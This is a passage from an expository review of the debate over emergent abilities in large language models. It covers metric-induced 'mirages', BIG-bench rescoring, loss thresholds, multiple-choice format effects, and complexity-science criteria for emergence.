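Berti and colleagues doubt that edit distance can measure skill at arithmetic, because it ignores the size of the numerical error. In their example, a model is asked for 4237 + 5487, which is 9724, and answers 2724. If each digit is a token, the answer differs from the correct one by only one token, although it is off by 7,000.

A model could also lower its edit distance without getting any better at adding. It might learn that sums of four-digit numbers have four or five digits and stop writing longer answers. Or it might learn to add only the last digits, which in this example would give it the final 4. If many small gains like these arrive one after another, the edit distance will fall smoothly whether or not the model gradually learns to carry.

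A model that gets most of the digits right must be doing something related to the sum, because random digits match at least three of the four places only about once in 270 attempts. So smooth improvement in edit distance is good evidence that small models are learning something relevant to the task, and weaker evidence that they are gradually learning to add. The case for gradual learning would be much stronger if other measures of the same answers also improved smoothly, such as the size of the numerical error or how often the model handles a carry correctly.

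Other critics reply that people who ask for a sum want the exact answer, so exact match measures the ability they care about. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and say they know of no research on whether people's judgements of an answer have such a threshold.

### Where the jumps occur in BIG-bench

In early 2023, outsiders could not query most of the other model families with reported jumps, so Schaeffer and colleagues used published results on BIG-bench. They reasoned that a model's jump on a task should appear under every reasonable metric if jumps come from the models, but that jumps should appear mostly under a few strict metrics if they come from the metrics.

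"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) found that possible emergent abilities on the BIG-bench benchmark were concentrated in a few metrics. The paper applied the BIG-bench researchers' breakthrough measure, which compares the total gain in a model family with the typical gain between neighbouring sizes, to every combination of task, metric and model family. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed any possible emergent abilities. Only 4 of the 39 appeared in a list annotated by hand by Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper on emergent abilities, and multiple-choice grade and exact match together accounted for more than 92% of the abilities on that list.

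Berti and colleagues think the cut-off in the first count is too strict. They report that a combination had to score above 100 on the measure to count as emergent. Four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% on a task would get only 8.5, although most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% a jump. This criticism is fair, but it does not apply to the second count, which uses Wei's own labels of what is emergent.

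The 92% figure is hard to interpret because it depends on how often BIG-bench uses those two metrics. If nearly all tasks used them, nearly all jumps would occur under them even if the metrics didn't cause them. Schaeffer and colleagues partly address this by pointing out that BIG-bench often scores the same task in several ways, and that the jumps did not appear under the other metrics. A count of metrics also can't separate the effect of the scoring from the effect of the task, because testers tend to use exact match for tasks with a single correct answer, such as sums, and those may be the tasks on which models really do improve abruptly.

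To test whether the metric caused the jumps, Schaeffer and colleagues rescored existing outputs from Google's LaMDA, which are public for BIG-bench. They picked tasks on which LaMDA jumped under the multiple-choice grade metric and rescored the same outputs with the Brier score, which responds to every change in the probability of the right option. The jumps disappeared, which also weakens the argument that Wei and colleagues had drawn from classification tasks.

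The result covers very few tasks. Berti and colleagues count three where changing the metric removed the jump, and add that a task on Swahili proverbs had not jumped under the original metric either. In 2022, Wei and colleagues rescored three other tasks with partial-credit metrics and found that the jump remained in all of them. Both sets are too small to show whether changing the metric usually removes the jump.

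Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest that claims of emergence may not have allowed for chance. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, and with about 40 metrics and 10 model families there are up to 88,000 curves to search for jumps. If random noise made only one flat curve in 10,000 look like a jump, searching them all would still turn up about nine. Chance could explain isolated jumps on small tests, but not GPT-3's rise in three-digit addition, which is far too large to be noise.

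### Making jumps in vision models

If strict metrics cause jumps, researchers should be able to produce a jump wherever they like by choosing a strict metric. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this with image-processing networks because, as far as they knew, nobody had reported abrupt new abilities in them. According to Stanford HAI's news article on the research, *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, vision researchers use less strict metrics than those common in language research.

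The simplest of the three experiments used networks that recognise handwritten digits. As the networks grew, the share of digits they classified correctly rose smoothly. The researchers then gave credit only when a network correctly classified every digit in a set of up to five, and this new score stayed low before rising steeply. A network that recognises 70% of single digits gets about 17% of five-digit sets fully right, and one that recognises 90% gets about 59%. These are the same numbers as in the derivation, and the assumption of independence is sound here because the digits in a set are unrelated images.

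They also trained transformers, the type of network used in most language models, to classify short sequences of handwritten characters. They again gave a network credit only if it classified the whole sequence correctly, and they got a similar curve.

The remaining experiment used images rather than sequences. The researchers trained autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image into a small set of numbers and then rebuild the image from them. The average error in the rebuilt images fell smoothly as the networks got larger. The researchers then invented a metric that measures the share of images with an error below a fixed cut-off. For some cut-offs, the score stayed near zero and then rose sharply, because a small general improvement brought many images below the cut-off at about the same network size. The resulting graph looks much like the published one for BIG-bench's periodic-table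 task.

These experiments show that a strict metric is enough to produce a jump when the underlying improvement is smooth. They cannot show that strict metrics caused the jumps in language models, because an abrupt change inside a model could produce the same kind of graph. So the shape of an accuracy curve is not, by itself, evidence for either explanation.

### What Schaeffer and colleagues concluded

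In the published paper, Schaeffer and colleagues claim less than the title might suggest. They conclude that some of the abilities reported earlier appear to be mirages, and that smooth improvement combined with a strict metric would be enough to explain them. They say they are not claiming "that large language models cannot display emergent abilities".

In a May 2023 draft, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that the choice of metric was "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". They weakened this to "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" in the version presented at the NeurIPS conference later that year. Both versions include the disclaimer, but in the later one they added that their explanation and its rivals could both be true, with some abilities appearing abruptly and others only seeming to.

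Schaeffer and colleagues discuss two of those rival explanations. Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed that loss follows a power law with one or more breaks, so the rate of improvement changes at certain sizes. The derivation shows that a mirage can arise without such breaks, but it does not rule them out. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed that networks learn text prediction as a collection of separate small skills. A larger network learns more of them, and a task that needs a particular combination becomes possible only when the network has learned every skill in it. Schaeffer and colleagues called this a very interesting hypothesis that deserved more study.

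Popular accounts were less careful. The Stanford HAI article has a section headed "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable", which goes well beyond the evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored other researchers' published results and did not forecast any model's performance before it was trained. Critics have similarly complained that it is easy to find a smooth metric once the jump has happened.

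Their advice to researchers is sound even if some jumps turn out to be real. They advise researchers who want to forecast how performance on a task will scale to prefer a metric with partial credit, and those who need exact match to ask enough questions to measure very low scores. They also ask developers to release models and their outputs, because nobody else can rescore a claimed jump without the outputs.

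### Thousands of models on a public leaderboard

Most of the evidence on both sides comes from a few model families with four to eight sizes each. In *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs*, Sun, Wang and Søgaard (2024) looked at 1,186 models, using scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that tests models on the same questions. The models ranged from 10 million to 180 billion parameters, and the six benchmarks covered school science, common sense, general knowledge, math word problems and resistance to popular falsehoods.

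For each benchmark, they fitted a flexible curve of the score against the number of parameters, with an adjustment for each architecture. They report that none of the six curves has the flat initial stage that an emergent ability should show. Scores rose fairly steadily up to about 7 billion parameters. Beyond that, scores on word problems and one test of common sense kept improving, school science levelled off, and the score for resisting falsehoods ended lower than it began.

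Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 follow-up by Sun and Wang, which added 4,569 models and six harder benchmarks. Again, none of the curves had a sharp transition. On the harder benchmarks, gains became unpredictable above about 84 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, and scores declined on three of the six. Sun and Wang call the pattern "gradual emergent abilities".

These findings support only part of the mirage view. They are evidence against sharp jumps, but Sun and colleagues emphasise that performance became harder to predict at large sizes, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues expected it to be predictable. The findings also don't show that metrics cause the jumps seen elsewhere, because the leaderboard's curves were gradual even though it recorded ordinary accuracy, mostly without partial credit.

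The method would also have trouble detecting jumps if they existed. Suppose ten model families each jump from 0% to 100% on a task, but at ten different sizes. Their average rises in steps of ten points and looks gradual, although every family jumped. This is realistic, because Google's PaLM beat chance on some tasks at less than half the size of GPT-3 and LaMDA models that still failed them. The adjustment for architecture does not fix this, because it moves each group's curve up or down but not sideways. The fitting method also favours smooth curves, so it tends to round off any sudden step.

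The models' sizes are also unevenly spread. A fifth of the models have between 6.53 and 6.65 billion parameters, and only about 2% have more than 35 billion. Models of the same size may also have had very different amounts of training, which the number of parameters does not capture. One of the curves seems to contradict the general finding, because Sun and colleagues say that MMLU scores did not increase until about 1.3 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues reported a similar flat start and later rise for MMLU in 2022, although at much larger sizes.

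A fairer test for jumps would compare many sizes of model from one family, all trained in the same way, but few developers have published such a series. Another option is to look at the best models instead of the average. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) used the leaderboard to estimate the highest accuracy that models could reach on each task, then compared the estimates with newer models, including some released near the end of 2025. The newer models stayed within the estimated limits on every task except the hardest mathematics problems, where several exceeded them. Many of the newer models had only 1 to 4 billion parameters, so the comparison mostly tests whether the limits hold over time and provides little evidence about what happens when models become much larger.

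## The case that the jumps survive a change of metric

The mirage view assumes that the loss on a task falls smoothly and that a strict metric makes the improvement look sudden. This cannot explain a jump in the loss itself, or one that remains when testers give credit for partly correct answers. Wei gave examples of both in a 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. A year later, researchers at the Chinese AI company Zhipu and Tsinghua University trained 31 models and reported that some abilities still had a clear starting point under continuous metrics, which respond to every small change in a model's probabilities.

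### Kinks, dips and chains of thought

Wei accepts that some jumps disappear under a softer metric but denies that all of them do. The best example is a BIG-bench task on the International Phonetic Alphabet, a set of symbols for pronunciation. The loss on the correct answer has a large kink that nobody could have predicted from the smaller models. Exact match cannot have caused the kink, because the loss changes with any change in the probability of the correct answer. So this task lacks the smooth loss curve that the mirage argument assumes. But this is one task, and the loss is slightly smoother on another that Wei shows, a modified form of arithmetic.

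Wei also cites the BIG-bench tasks in the 2022 paper that still showed jumps under partial-credit metrics. Berti and colleagues add a jump in French-to-English translation that Steinhardt noticed in 2022. It was scored with BLEU, which compares a translation with a human one and usually combines the match rates for single words and for runs of two, three and four words. A translation with many correct words but few correct phrases scores very low, so BLEU has some of the same problem as exact match, and this jump is weaker evidence than the kink in the loss.

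On some tasks, performance falls over several model sizes and then rises steeply, giving a U-shaped curve. Wei doubts that a different metric or graph would make such a curve smooth. Under the mirage view's formula for exact match, the score rises whenever the chance of getting each token right rises, so a dip means that chance has fallen. On a multiple-choice test, accuracy can fall while the right option gains probability, but only if a wrong option gains more. In both cases the model has got worse in some way, at least for a while, but this doesn't show that the recovery is abrupt.

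An average score can also stay flat while accuracy on some questions falls. Berti and colleagues describe work by Wu and Lo, who sorted the questions in the MMLU exam into ten groups by difficulty. As models grew, accuracy on the hard questions fell before it rose, while accuracy on the easy ones peaked, dipped and rose again. These changes cancelled out over a range of smaller models, so the overall score hardly changed. It rose sharply once the trends stopped offsetting each other.

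Wei's last example is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Small models do worse with it than when they answer directly, and large models do much better. Wei takes this as a sign of a qualitative change and suggests that small models cannot sustain a long chain of reasoning, so their attempts lead to worse answers.

A gradual gain in reliability would also make chain-of-thought prompting hurt small models and help large ones. Suppose a problem takes four steps and a model answering directly is right 15% of the time. If it gets each step right half the time, writing out the steps lowers its success rate to 6%. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, writing them out raises the rate to 66%. Small and large models therefore do respond differently to chain-of-thought prompting, but the reversal is not evidence that anything changed suddenly.

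### Logarithmic axes and missing model sizes

Graphs of emergent abilities usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, where each step multiplies the model's size. Some critics suspected that the jumps would look smooth on a linear axis. Wei redrew one of the arithmetic graphs from the 2022 paper with a linear axis, and the rise between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still visible.

GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition show the same thing. Up to 6.7 billion parameters, accuracy rose by about 0.1 percentage points for each extra billion. Between 6.7 and 13 billion it rose by 1.2 points per billion, and between 13 and 175 billion by 0.4 on average. On a linear axis the curve still turns upwards, but most of the improvement is spread over 162 billion parameters and looks much less sudden. Wei defends the logarithmic axis by arguing that developers multiply the size of their models. Google's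 PaLM models, for example, have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. This is a fair defence if the aim is to predict what the next model will do, because it will probably be several times larger.

A related objection is that the curves would be continuous if developers trained enough sizes in between, since adding one parameter to a model with a million would not raise its score from random guessing to 90%. Wei agrees that this is reasonable in theory, but replies that performance would still be flat up to some size and then rise, and that researchers could not predict that size from the flat part. He says that some of GPT-4's results were predictable from models with about a thousandth of its compute, while other behaviours are unpredictable even from models with half the compute. With this reply, Wei gives up the idea of a literal break in the curve. His reply supports only the claim that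 the rise is unpredictable for people who extrapolate the score itself.

### Ability plotted against loss

Model size is a poor measure of how much a model has learned, because a small model with a lot of training can beat a large one with little. For example, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, therefore compared models by their pre-training loss.

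The researchers trained all their models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, using the same tokenizer and type of network. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on between 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens each, and tested them roughly every 43 billion tokens. The other 28 models had between 300 million and 6 billion parameters and were trained on at most 500 billion tokens.

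The tests came from 12 datasets, six in each language, covering trivia, common sense, reading comprehension, working out what a pronoun refers to, exams and math word problems. When Du and colleagues plotted the scores against loss, models of different sizes fell on the same curve. A small model late in training did about as well as a large model early in training if their losses were equal. The points did not fall on one curve when they plotted the scores against compute.

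On eight datasets, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, the math word problems in GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), the models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then they began to improve. A model with a loss of 2.2 typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 11%. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so luck should move a guesser's score by less than half a point in most cases, and the flat stretch there is not a result of too few questions.

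However, only the three longest training runs show the improvement. The 28 other models stayed near chance on all four datasets, so they confirm only the flat part of the curve. Du and colleagues also took losses and scores for four LLaMA models from published graphs, and most of the points again fell on one curve. Those graphs cover question answering and common sense, where scores improve without a threshold, so they support the link between loss and performance but don't test the figure of 2.2.

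From these results Du and colleagues proposed a new definition: an ability is emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. In their notation, performance above chance is

f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where L is the loss, η is the threshold and f(L) increases as the loss falls. For a fixed amount of training text, they use the usual scaling law for a model with N parameters:

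L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where N₀ is a constant and L∞ is again the floor. Setting L(N) equal to η gives the size at which the ability appears:

N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

A small change in the loss can greatly change the number of parameters at which an ability appears, which helps to explain why the reported thresholds differ so much between model families. With invented values of 2.2 for η, 1.7 for L∞ and 0.1 for α, if more training text lowers L∞ to 1.6, the gap between η and L∞ grows from 0.5 to 0.6, and the ability appears in a model about one sixth of the size.

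Du and colleagues acknowledge a practical drawback of the new definition. Loss depends on the training text and on how developers split it into tokens, so a loss of 2.2 in one family of models is not comparable with a loss of 2.2 in another.

### Whether the Brier score shows earlier progress

To test the mirage view, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the Brier score and the probability of the right option. Both have a turning point like the one in accuracy. But the Brier score was already improving before the loss reached 2.2, as one would expect if the models were making progress that did not show up in accuracy.

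Du and colleagues do not count this early improvement as progress. They compare two hypothetical models that ignore the question. One always gives option A a probability of 1 and has an average Brier score of 1.5. The other gives every option the same probability and scores 0.75, the score for guessing. The second has half the error only because it is less confident. They therefore count only scores below 0.75 as progress on the exam, and the models did not achieve such scores until their loss reached the threshold.

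Du and colleagues are right that a fall in the Brier score towards 0.75 does not prove that a model is learning the subject, but it doesn't rule out learning either. A model that always gives one option 90%, splits the rest evenly and is right on 30% of the questions does better than guessing, yet its Brier score is 1.23. The probability of the right option is a better test. When the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters, any model that ignores the question gives the right one 25% on average, however confident it is. Du and colleagues report early improvement only for the Brier score, which supports their reading.

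They make the same criticism of the test in which Schaeffer and colleagues removed jumps by rescoring LaMDA's answers. The published Brier scores look too low to them, so they suspect Schaeffer and colleagues divided each score by the number of options. Guessing would then score between 0.16 and 0.25 on the four tasks, and only the largest model did better. If they are right, the smooth curves mostly show models improving from worse than guessing to about as good as guessing.

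They also object to using the loss on the right answer alone. Xia and colleagues had found that this loss falls smoothly on almost all BIG-bench tasks. But the loss on the wrong answers was falling too, and the two losses separated only near the end of training. A model that has merely learned what exam answers look like will give all the options more probability. This weakens a result from the 2022 paper, which found that LaMDA's loss on the correct answer improved while its scores were still near chance. Some of that improvement may have had nothing to do with telling right answers from wrong ones.

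Du and colleagues did not try continuous metrics on either set of math problems. These problems take several steps, and the models got credit only for an exactly correct final answer. The mirage view predicts scores to start out flat under these conditions, so its original objection could still apply to two of the four thresholds.

### A bend is not a leap

None of this shows a sudden leap in ability at a loss of 2.2. Du and colleagues write that performance "gradually climbs" after that point. Berti and colleagues overstate the same results by describing them as an abrupt improvement. The formula with η allows a leap but does not require one, because f(L) can start at zero and rise slowly.

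Models from many developers show the same shape. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They fitted a line that stays at chance up to a certain amount of compute and then rises by a fixed number of points for every tenfold increase. After adjusting for whether a model came out before or after November 2023, they found that the line accounted for more than 90% of the variation in scores on both MMLU and GSM8K. The line's slope changes abruptly, but the score doesn't jump. When scores are this close to chance, it is also impossible to tell an abrupt change in slope from a curve that starts to rise very slowly.

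These results therefore support the claim of unpredictability, at least for forecasts that extrapolate test scores. They are much weaker evidence for sharpness.

Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which the change was closer to a jump. Researchers mixed a small share of invented biographies into ordinary web text and trained models of different sizes on it. Below a critical model size, or a critical share of biographies, the models memorised almost nothing about the people, even when each fact appeared thousands of times, but above it they began to learn the facts. The transition also appeared in the loss on unseen text, so a strict metric did not cause it.

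### Does the same loss always mean the same abilities?

Later research supports the link between loss and ability when the training data stay the same. The review *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models with equal loss were equally capable even when they differed in size, design or way of splitting text. It also concludes that careful choice of metric reduces but does not eliminate irregular test results. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), a small-scale study of how models recall sequences from earlier in a prompt, found that larger models needed fewer training examples than smaller ones to learn to resume a sequence, but that models of all sizes learned to do so at about the same loss.

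The link between loss and ability is looser when the training data change. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhady and colleagues, who trained Llama 2, a mainly English model, further in Basque. One version was trained only on Basque and the other on a mix that included 20% English. They ended up almost equally good at predicting Basque text, but the version with some English gained eight points on multiple-choice tests between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other made no such jump. Berti and colleagues say that this directly contradicts Du and colleagues. It contradicts the general idea that loss determines ability, but Du and colleagues made their claim only for a fixed body of training text.

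The Basque experiment also gives the mirage view some support. In the version without English, the model's preference for right answers over wrong ones began to weaken immediately, but the test scores didn't fall until around step 3,000, when the preference had weakened enough to change which option ranked highest.

Even when trained on the same data, models with equal loss can perform differently. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in weight decay, a training setting that keeps parameters small. Some had similar losses but performed differently on later tasks, and in some comparisons the model with the lower loss did worse.

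*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) adopts two claims from Du and colleagues, that abilities follow loss more closely than they follow parameter count and that emergence often reflects a threshold in loss. Several groups now support the first claim. The threshold is less certain, because it is not clear what models learn when they reach it. Berti and colleagues note that the evidence is only a correlation and suspect that some other change in the model both lowers the loss and produces the ability.

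### Learning to answer with a letter

On MMLU, that other change may be learning to handle the multiple-choice format. Each question normally lists four options, labelled A to D, and the model has to produce the right letter. A model might correctly complete "The Earth's core is mostly" with "iron" and still fail to answer B when iron is option B.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues write in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) that performance on MMLU jumps after a model learns the multiple-choice format. They cite Hu and Frank's *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024), but Hu and Frank did not test MMLU or lettered answers. They borrowed an idea from research on children, who may fail a test because they don't understand the question or can't express the answer. They asked whether such extra demands hold small models back more than large ones.

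Hu and Frank tested 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on an easier and a harder version of each of four tasks. In one task, the easier version checked whether a model gave a grammatical sentence more probability than an ungrammatical one. The harder version presented both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, and asked the model to reply with the number of the better one. Models generally scored lower on the harder versions, and the gap tended to be larger for smaller models. This interaction was statistically significant in three of the four tasks. The numbered sentences are the study's closest match to MMLU's format, and on them the Pythia and OLMo models did barely better than guessing. These results make the format explanation plausible, but the study did not test it.

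*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, provides more direct evidence. It compares MMLU's usual letter format with the cloze format, in which testers put each possible answer after the question in turn, without showing the model a list, and choose the one the model gives the highest probability, usually after correcting for length. OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, scored at chance in the letter format until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens. The cloze format showed that it was picking up knowledge well before then. Even Pythia with 1 billion parameters scored 31% in the cloze format, six points above guessing.

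Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the effects of format and metric separately. MMLU's late start remained when they used the Brier score, as Du and colleagues had found. When they switched to the cloze format and kept ordinary accuracy, performance rose more smoothly and predictably. They also rewrote ARC and HellaSwag, two tests that normally use the cloze format, with lettered options. Both then had a late start, even under the Brier score. Since the questions were the same, the format must have been responsible.

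In another test, they gave the older models extra training on questions from other multiple-choice exams. Before this training, scores on MMLU began to rise at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs of pre-training compute. After 64,000 practice questions, the scores began to rise at 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, about 23 times less. The models probably learned some facts from the questions too, but the full practice set has only about 30 million tokens, which is very little text for an exam that covers 57 subjects.

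The format also explains why continuous metrics don't show what small models have learned. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues mention that small models have a strong bias towards option A. A model that always chooses A gives the right letter an average probability of 25%, even if it has learned many of the answers. The Brier score and the probability of the right option both depend on the letters' probabilities, so neither can measure what the model has learned but not yet connected with a letter.

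Later results also suggest that answering multiple-choice questions is a separate skill. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when a model could produce facts in different kinds of task. The model became competent at completing sentences after 70,000 training steps, at open questions after 85,000 and at multiple-choice questions after 99,000. But Gu and colleagues found that the cloze format understates what strong models can do, and *Models Know Models Best* (2026) similarly reports an MMLU score of 63.6% with letters and 40.1% with cloze. Scores with letters therefore understate what weak models know and reflect more of what strong models know, which makes the rise from weak to strong models steeper.

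Learning to answer with the option letters is a real change in the model, so the late rise in MMLU scores is not an effect of the metric, which is what Schaeffer and colleagues meant by a mirage. But the new ability is much narrower than what the exam is meant to test. The models had been learning history and law for some time before they could show it in this format.

This explanation does not fit well with Du and colleagues' results on RACE, a reading-comprehension test. RACE uses multiple-choice questions in a format similar to MMLU's, but the models improved on it from the start. Du and colleagues think MMLU has a threshold because it is harder. RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer, while MMLU requires knowledge at high-school to professional level. If the models had to answer both tests with letters, the format alone cannot explain the difference.

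The format explanation also does not cover GSM8K, which has no lettered options. On GSM8K, too, extra training lowered the amount of compute at which scores began to rise, but this training used about 600,000 math examples, so the models may have learned mathematics and not just the style of the test. It is still unexplained why GSM8K and the two exams have thresholds at about the same loss.

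## The case that emergence is about internal organisation, with or without a jump

The arguments over metrics, loss and test formats are all about the shape of a curve. Krakauer and colleagues think no curve of test scores, smooth or abrupt, can show that an ability is emergent. In complexity science, their field, a claim of emergence needs evidence of an internal organisation that allows a much simpler description. The philosopher Havlík also thinks both camps focus on the wrong evidence, but he argues that networks have emergent abilities because of the kind of system they are.

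### Describing a system without its details

Coarse-graining means replacing many small-scale details with a few variables that still predict the system. In the automaton Spreading Life, the width of the square of live cells always increases by two, so the width is enough to predict the next step. For a square five cells wide, this one number replaces the individual states of 25 live cells.

Most summaries don't work this well. In the Game of Life, the number of live cells does not predict the next number, because the R pentomino's five live cells become six while five live cells in a row become nine. A summary can also be predictable but useless. If we gave every pattern the same label, we could predict the label perfectly and learn nothing. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) therefore requires a usable summary to reproduce how the system changes, and each of its states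 to be a good enough stand-in for the detailed states it covers.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, write the requirement about prediction as

I(z_{t+1}; z_t, x_t) ≈ I(z_{t+1}; z_t)

where x_t is the detailed activity inside a language model at step t, z_t is the summary of it, and I measures how much information one quantity gives about another. Once someone knows the current summary, the details add almost nothing to a forecast of the next one. Krakauer and colleagues call this "screening off" the details. Their main example is a fluid, which engineers can describe by its mass and pressure without tracking a single molecule. Nothing about that description depends on the fluid changing suddenly, so they do not require an abrupt change.

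A network's organisation can change while its performance improves steadily. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, trained a small recurrent network, not a language model, to predict the next point on the paths of several chaotic systems. Its 500 units had fixed random connections and fed a trained layer of ten numbers. The prediction error fell throughout training. The researchers also measured how well a summary of the trained layer predicted its own next state, beyond what the individual units could predict about it. This measure fell for about ten passes through the data and then rose until training ended. The late rise disappeared when they scrambled the order of the targets, so it came from learning how the systems change over time. Only a positive value would have proved emergence, and the measure stayed negative, so the result shows just a trend.

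### Five conditions, and the problem of training

Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and say that the word "emergence" typically applies when at least some of them hold:

1. Scaling: adding more parts of the same general kind produces a new internal organisation that has a simple description.
2. Criticality: the system changes rapidly when some quantity passes a threshold, and its new organisation can be described in a new way.
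3. Compression: the system builds compressed internal representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
4. Novel bases: the system finds a small "alphabet" of building blocks and composes everything else from them, as a screen mixes all its colours from red, green and blue.
5. Generalisation: what the system learns on one task also works on different tasks.

Of the conditions on the list, only criticality involves an abrupt change, and even that change must lead to a new description. The list is not a strict test, because it leaves open how many conditions are enough. They conclude with a stricter requirement for language models, which is that researchers must at least identify the coarse-grained variables that produce the ability.

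Training makes it harder to show that a language model's abilities are emergent. Krakauer and colleagues distinguish "knowledge-out" systems, in which simple parts following simple rules produce complex behaviour, from "knowledge-in" systems, which absorb structure from a complex environment. A quartz crystal, which is a knowledge-out system, produces a voltage under pressure although nobody designed or trained its atoms to do so. Brains, economies and language models are knowledge-in systems. Training adjusts a language model's parameters to fit text that already contains grammar, facts and worked sums, so it may have put an impressive ability into the model piece by piece. In the extreme case, the model would have an internal detail for every detail of the world, and no simpler description of the model would exist.

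Knowledge-in systems can still have emergent properties. For example, each bird in a flock keeps its distance from its neighbours, matches their direction and stays close to the group, and the flock as a whole steers around obstacles. But Krakauer and colleagues want evidence about the small-scale mechanism in such systems as well as the large-scale behaviour.

They go further at one point, writing that we would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it. This cannot be a general rule, because they also accept a trained image network as a case of emergence. Their distinction is more useful as a warning that good performance may come from a large amount of absorbed detail, so researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether it does.

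### Which evidence they accept

By this standard, a jump on a benchmark is not enough to show emergence. A computer program may do nothing useful until someone writes its final control loop. Its performance then jumps, but Krakauer and colleagues do not count completing a program as emergence.

They also object to comparing the jumps with freezing, arguing that temperature is a single quantity while "scale" covers a vast number of interdependent parameters or words. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because temperature also summarises the motion of a huge number of molecules, and an experimenter can choose a model's parameter count much as a physicist chooses a temperature.

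They do not accept double descent as evidence of emergence either. In double descent, a network's error on new data falls as the network gets larger, rises for a while and then falls again. Linear regression, one of the simplest statistical methods, can produce the same curve, so the curve does not by itself show that a network has reorganised.

Krakauer and colleagues find an unpublished result by Guth and Ménard more convincing. At the peak of the double-descent curve, the statistical pattern of the weights in an image-processing network changed from one mathematical form to another. They call this an emergent capability because a new internal structure appeared together with better performance. But their definition also requires a few variables that predict what the network will do, and a new pattern in the weights does not by itself supply them. They also mention as a candidate a study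 by Chen and colleagues, in which a language model's loss dropped as the model acquired an internal representation of syntax.

Krakauer and colleagues discussed OthelloGPT at greater length than any other candidate. Li and colleagues trained this network only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it contained a representation of the board. The board is a good coarse-graining of the game so far, because many orders of play lead to the same position, and the legal moves depend only on the position and whose turn it is. Krakauer and colleagues were not sure that the network used this representation to predict moves. They also cited another group's finding that the supposed board model was a large "bag of heuristics", which may not be much of a compression.

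Later work makes it more likely that the network uses the board. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) counts Li and colleagues' interventions on the internal board as evidence that the board matters to move prediction, even for positions that ordinary play cannot reach. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), when Li and colleagues removed a quarter of the game tree from the training data, the network still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary games, so it had not simply memorised games. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found the board in seven language models, and *MetaOthello* (2026) cites further studies that support a causal role for the board.

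The doubt about compression remains, because a network could represent the board accurately and still update it with many separate rules. OthelloGPT also provides no evidence about abilities that appear as models grow, since the original finding did not involve scaling.

For larger language models, Ustaomeroglu and Qu come close to what Krakauer and colleagues ask for. A language model's middle layer produces thousands of numbers for each token. Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained a small network to compress these into a summary of 128 numbers that predicts its own next values. For every combination of model and dataset, the summary did this better than the raw activity or other common summaries predicted their own next values. When OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B solved math problems, its summary passed through recognisable phases, such as setting up the problem, manipulating symbols and checking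 candidate answers. The summary's predictability is not very surprising, because the researchers trained it to be predictable. Their stronger evidence is that pushing the model towards particular summary states changed its reasoning in the corresponding way.

Krakauer and colleagues set a higher bar for emergent intelligence than for emergent capabilities. It requires solving a broad range of problems with a few adaptable ideas, as physicists do when they apply the inverse square law to gravity, sound and electric charge. They think language models have at best emergent capabilities. Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, objects that much human expertise would also fail this test. In one experiment, people read about a general who splits up an army so that it can converge on a fortress from several directions. They were then asked how to destroy a tumour with rays too weak to harm healthy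 tissue. Only 3 of 15 thought of aiming rays from several directions when nobody told them that the story was relevant. Similarly, chess experts lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed at random.

Kilov is writing about intelligence, but the objection also limits what the coarse-graining criterion can show about a single ability. If an expert's skill consists of thousands of narrow routines, it has no compact description, but it is still a skill. So if researchers find no simple mechanism behind a model's ability, they can conclude that the ability is not emergent in this sense, but not that it is an illusion.

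### Havlík's argument from complexity

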